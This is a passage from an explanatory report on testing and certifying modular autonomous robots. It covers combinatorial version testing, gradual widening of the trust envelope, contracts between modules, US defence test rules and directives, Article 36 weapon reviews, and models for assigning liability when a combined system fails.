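| 4 | New | New | Old |

The robot's six modules form 15 pairs, and the versions in each pair can be combined in nine ways, which makes 135 version pairs in all. Each test covers 15 of them, so nine tests would be enough if no version pair repeated. With six modules some repetition is unavoidable, and the smallest set that covers every version pair has 12 tests, which take six days. If a maker then releases a fourth version of one module, three more tests pair it with every version of the other five.

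The method also works well for larger networks. Three robots with six such modules each have about 387 million combinations, but about 15 tests cover every pair. These tests are hard to arrange because all the owners have to bring their machines and install old versions on request.

As the table shows, the method never tests all three new versions together, although the robot will run that combination once the updates are complete. Suppose the three programs share a processor, and each old version takes 20 per cent of the processor's time while each new version takes 35 per cent. Two new programs and one old one take 90 per cent, so all four tests pass. Three new programs need 105 per cent, so the robot begins to detect obstacles late.

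For the six-module robot, there are 540 ways to choose three modules and a version of each, and 12 tests can cover at most 240 of them. Covering them all takes about 33 tests. A precaution that needs fewer tests is to add to the 12 only the few combinations that the owners plan to use.

Failures that need three causes seem to be less common. In a 2004 paper, Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo compared failure reports from four kinds of software, including medical devices and a NASA database. One or two conditions were enough to trigger between 70 and 97 per cent of the failures. But those conditions were mostly inputs and settings within one product, so the figures are only a rough guide to failures involving modules from different firms.

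### The trust envelope

A combination that passes on a dry track may still fail on a wet slope. The Army Science Board accepted that nobody can test an adaptive robot under every mixture of surroundings, events and faults. Its answer, the gradual clearing of the "trust envelope" mentioned earlier, copies the steps that test pilots follow with a new aircraft:

1. Engineers build a detailed simulation, and the pilots train on it until they know what to expect.
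2. The first real flights are straight and level, with instruments recording everything.
3. Engineers compare the recordings with the simulation. They correct the simulation where it was wrong and the aircraft where it misbehaved.
4. The next flights have slightly wider limits, and the cycle repeats.
5. Pilots finally fly a chosen set of stressful conditions. If the simulation predicts these well, engineers rely on it for the conditions that nobody flew.

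Tests of the ground robot might begin at walking pace in an empty car park, then add slopes, rain and people. The Army Science Board also suggested that soldiers could consult the finished simulation in the field when deciding how much to let a robot do.

The fifth step makes testing affordable, and it works for an aircraft because physics lets testers predict what happens between the points they tested. Braking is a simple example. A robot that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in 8 metres from 8 metres a second and in 18 metres from 12. Nobody has to test it at 10 metres a second, because the formula that fits those two results gives 12.5 metres. Aircraft have some abrupt limits, such as flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing within seconds. But theory gives testers a rough idea of where flutter begins, and their instruments usually show vibrations taking longer to die away as the aircraft approaches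 that point.

Testers have no comparable theory for predicting how a learned image program will behave between the conditions they tested. The program might find a person in a yellow jacket at noon and at dusk but miss the same person at four o'clock, when the jacket matches the wet clay behind it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that components whose inner workings testers can't inspect have "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

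Without a theory that predicts failures, testers have to estimate the failure rate from repeated trials. If a robot passes *n* independent trials with no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. When the image program changes, testers have to start the trials again unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the failure rate. Simulation can provide enough trials, provided that simulated images cause the same errors in the program as real ones.

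The analogy with aircraft is weaker still because military robots face opponents who look for their weak points. If a program fails in 1 per cent of conditions, a hundred random tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing the problem. Someone who captures a robot can take their time finding a condition that makes it fail and then recreate it every time, so a low average failure rate offers little reassurance.

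The board's proposal therefore suits vehicle control software much better than mission autonomy. Widening the limits gradually is still sensible for learned software, but engineers should be far more reluctant to assume that the robot is safe between the points they tested. The robot could store a record of the light, slope and weather conditions in which it has passed its tests, and request closer supervision outside them. This would protect people only against conditions that somebody thought to measure, which are unlikely to include a person wearing a jacket the colour of wet clay.

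### Contracts between modules

Engineers can find some mismatches before they run the robot at all. In an assume-guarantee contract, the maker of a module states what the module needs from its surroundings and what it will deliver if it gets it. Two of the ground robot's modules might have these contracts:

| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning | At least six satellites in view | A position correct to within 5 metres |
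| Route planning | A position correct to within 2 metres | The robot stays at least 1 metre from any drop |

The two modules are compatible only if the planner can tolerate every error that the positioning contract permits. The contract permits a 4-metre error but the planner cannot tolerate one, so a program that compares the two modules' contracts can reject the pair at once. A field test might not reveal the problem, because on a clear day the actual error might be only 1 metre. If the planner keeps its routes 3 metres from a drop, an error of 2 metres leaves the promised metre of clearance, but an error of 5 metres could put the robot 2 metres over the edge. The owners can buy a better positioning module or have the planner keep its routes 6 metres from any drop.

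Contracts also let engineers replace a module with any new version that assumes no more and guarantees no less. A positioning module that guarantees 1-metre accuracy with five satellites would qualify, but one that needs ten satellites for the same accuracy would not, even though it is more accurate than the old module. With six modules in three versions each, engineers would check 18 versions against their own contracts instead of checking 729 combinations.

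The same reasoning could have exposed the problem with the two drones that kept climbing to stay clear of each other. Each maker could truthfully guarantee a vertical gap, assuming the other drone held its height. Comparing the two contracts would have shown that neither maker had promised its drone would do so.

These checks depend on quantities that people can define and measure. A maker can guarantee that its shape-finder detects 99 per cent of people in images like those it was tested on, but no calculation can establish whether the smoke and rubble on a later mission will be "like" those images. A contract also guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, so with only four satellites in view the positioning module may report any position. And a contract covers only what somebody wrote down, so a new processor can overheat the laser scanner beside it without violating any contract if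 none of them mentions temperature.

### How the Air Force handbook approaches testing

Livermore and Leonard describe their Air Force handbook as "more of a compass, than a map". They advise test teams to run many small trials and use the results of each to plan the next, because the important conditions are often hard to guess beforehand. Early trials vary many conditions roughly to find the few that matter, and later trials measure those closely.

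Much of their advice is about testing unproven software cheaply. Besides a runtime monitor, they recommend flying new software on small drones before large aircraft, and combining real machines with simulated ones. For example, a real drone can test collision avoidance by flying towards an aircraft that exists only in its data. The software responds as it would to a real aircraft, without the risk of a collision, but testers still have to check separately that the drone's sensors can detect real aircraft.

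They also favour testing each function on its own. A joint search, for example, involves searching, identifying, tracking and coordinating with other vehicles. If testers record the messages between these functions, they can find out which one failed and why. But Livermore and Leonard define a complex system as one where the interactions matter as much as the parts, so separate tests aren't enough to approve the whole system. They also warn that software may comply with an open standard and still not work on a particular aircraft, because each aircraft needs its own translation layer. In a March 2025 report, the think tank CNAS similarly cautions that good scores for modules may not correspond to good performance in operations.

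Livermore and Leonard borrow a grading method from pilot training to judge the quality of the software's decisions. Evaluators grade the software from 0 to 4 on skills such as communication, risk management and decision-making, and a grade of "dangerous" ends the test at once. An evaluator can fail software that behaves unpredictably near crewed aircraft even if it never crosses a numerical limit. This grading is the closest thing mission software has to a pilot's licence, though it carries over imperfectly. An instructor who sees a pilot handle three emergencies well has some reason to expect good judgement in a fourth, but that inference is much weaker for learned software.

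### What has to happen after a change

For weapons, the binding rules are in Directive 3000.09, which also contains the requirement for human judgment discussed earlier. The 2023 text, as excerpted in the Department of Defense guidebook, requires realistic tests, including analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, before troops receive a system. After the first operational tests, any further change must be checked, with automated tools where feasible, to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features.

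The amount of testing a change requires depends on how it affects the machine's operating states. For the unarmed ground robot, these might be parked, waiting for approval, and driving. If an update adds a "follow a person" state, testers would have to examine the robot's behaviour in that state. If an update changes the permitted moves between states, for example by letting the robot go from parked to driving without waiting for approval, the whole system may need new operational tests. The service that owns the system must also watch for changes in the system's design or surroundings that call for more testing. The department recommends the same principles for autonomous systems that are not weapons.

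A change to the system's states, or to the permitted moves between them, is a better trigger for retesting than the size of a software change, since one altered line can remove an approval step. It works less well for learned software, because retraining an image-recognition program may change what the robot classifies as a person while leaving the states and permitted moves unchanged. The general rule on safety features would still apply, but testers would first have to recognise that the program affects safety.

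A weapon that has passed the directive's senior reviews needs another review if changes to its algorithms, missions or surroundings make it substantially different. The public can't tell how strictly officials apply this rule because the Pentagon has said little about it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). But Congress has required the department to report any waiver of the directive within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

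### A smaller test office and new rules

The directive leaves several of these decisions, including when a change requires new operational tests, to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created that office in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether weapons work. The director is also a member of the working group that supports the senior reviews (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

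In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He argued that much of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of equipment, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, but the cut left fewer independent people who can question a test plan or insist on another trial. If the number of software updates doubled while the staff halved, each remaining person would have about four times as many to consider.

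The rules have been changing too. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, took effect in December 2024. The department issued a manual on cyber testing in early 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). Procedures for AI-assisted software development came into force on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). AI-assisted development is likely to produce new versions faster, which adds to the testers' work.

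President Trump made the largest change on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. It also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days. Suppliers must not be able to "materially modify" an AI system that troops rely on without the government's knowledge and approval.

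Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treats the memorandum's demand for rigorous testing as a sign of new caution. But Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried in a letter to Hegseth about its short deadline and its order to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He asked what would offset the danger to friendly forces and civilians if the new directive shortened testing, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

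The text supports both readings because it requires speed and rigour without ranking them. For modular systems, the rule on suppliers' changes may be the most useful part, because nobody can retest a change they don't know about. Its value depends on what counts as "material". If suppliers are allowed to treat a retrained image program as routine maintenance, the rule will miss many of the changes that matter.

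### When a changed module makes a new weapon

Lawyers also have to decide when a changed system counts as new. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't define "new", and its drafters were not considering equipment that changes every week. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether people can direct the weapon at military targets and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

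In its 2006 guide to legal reviews of new weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross included existing weapons modified in ways that alter their function, and weapons that had passed a review but had since changed. On a narrower view, a software update makes a new weapon only if it gives the weapon a different purpose or effect.

The narrow view is more practical. Few states are known to have regular review procedures, and their lawyers could not examine every update. Waiting for a review might also delay a correction that helps a weapon recognize what it must not strike. But the case for the broad view is stronger where software selects the target. The lawfulness of such a weapon depends heavily on how well it tells soldiers from civilians, and that ability may lie entirely in one recognition module. Replacing that module can change whether the weapon is lawful, even though the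 weapon looks the same and has the same physical effect.

As a workable compromise, lawyers and engineers could agree at the first review which changes would reopen the review. These could include any change to what the software recognises, where the weapon may operate, or how a person can stop it. Other updates could go ahead after ordinary testing. The lawyers would also need the test results, because they can't judge whether a weapon distinguishes between people unless they have evidence of how often it fails to do so.

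Even a good list can miss a change in a system of systems, because the changed module may be on an unarmed drone that belongs to another service or country, while the weapon that acts on the drone's reports stays the same. Article 36 puts the duty to review on each state separately, so two allies can each complete a proper review while nobody reviews the combined system.

### Who answers for a failure

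Suppose the ground robot goes over a drop and injures a firefighter below. One firm built the vehicle, another wrote the autonomy software, a third supplied the radio network, and a fourth joined the parts. The brakes worked and the messages arrived on time. The position estimate was accurate to within the promised 5 metres, but the planner would have been safe with an error of 2 metres. Every component supplier can show that it delivered what it promised.

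There are four main proposals for deciding who should answer, and buyers can combine them:

| Proposal | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One firm answers for the whole robot | The buyer and the injured person know whom to approach | The firm will want a veto over every new module, which restores the dependence that modules were meant to end |
| The government acts as the integrator | It can change suppliers freely | It needs skilled staff, and governments are often hard to sue |
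| Each supplier answers for its own guarantees, and the integrator for how they fit | Blame follows the fault | It requires precise contracts and reliable records |
| A named official answers for the safety of the whole | Someone has a personal reason to ask awkward questions | The official needs real power to stop operations |

The third proposal works well in the example. Neither the positioning firm nor the planning firm broke a promise, so responsibility falls on whoever connected a 5-metre guarantee to a 2-metre assumption. The proposal is poorly suited to learned software, because a maker that promises its program will find 99 per cent of people hasn't broken that promise when the program misses one.

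American law protects suppliers further. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded a military contractor from claims over a faulty design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the firm had warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. In a modular robot, there may be no single firm that knows a combination of parts is dangerous, and so none that has to warn the government about it. A buyer could reduce this problem by requiring suppliers to disclose their assumptions as well as their products' performance.

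Official statements also differ on who is responsible. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The White House memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable, though in a passage about civil liberties and lawful use rather than accidents. These statements are compatible if the commander is responsible for the decision to send the robot and the engineers are responsible for telling the commander what it can't do. A commander who never learned that the planner needed a more accurate position could hardly have made that decision well.

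Britain adopted a version of the fourth proposal after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case, the documented argument that it was safe to fly, was badly flawed. The manufacturer, an outside adviser and the ministry's project team were all involved in preparing it, and each relied too readily on the others. The armed forces then appointed "duty holders", named officers who are personally responsible for the safety of particular aircraft and can stop them flying.

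A duty holder for a single aircraft type works within one chain of command. In the landslide search, the equivalent person in the rescue office would need the power to ground the fire brigade's drone after an update until someone had tested it with the other machines. The brigade would have to agree to this power before the search began.
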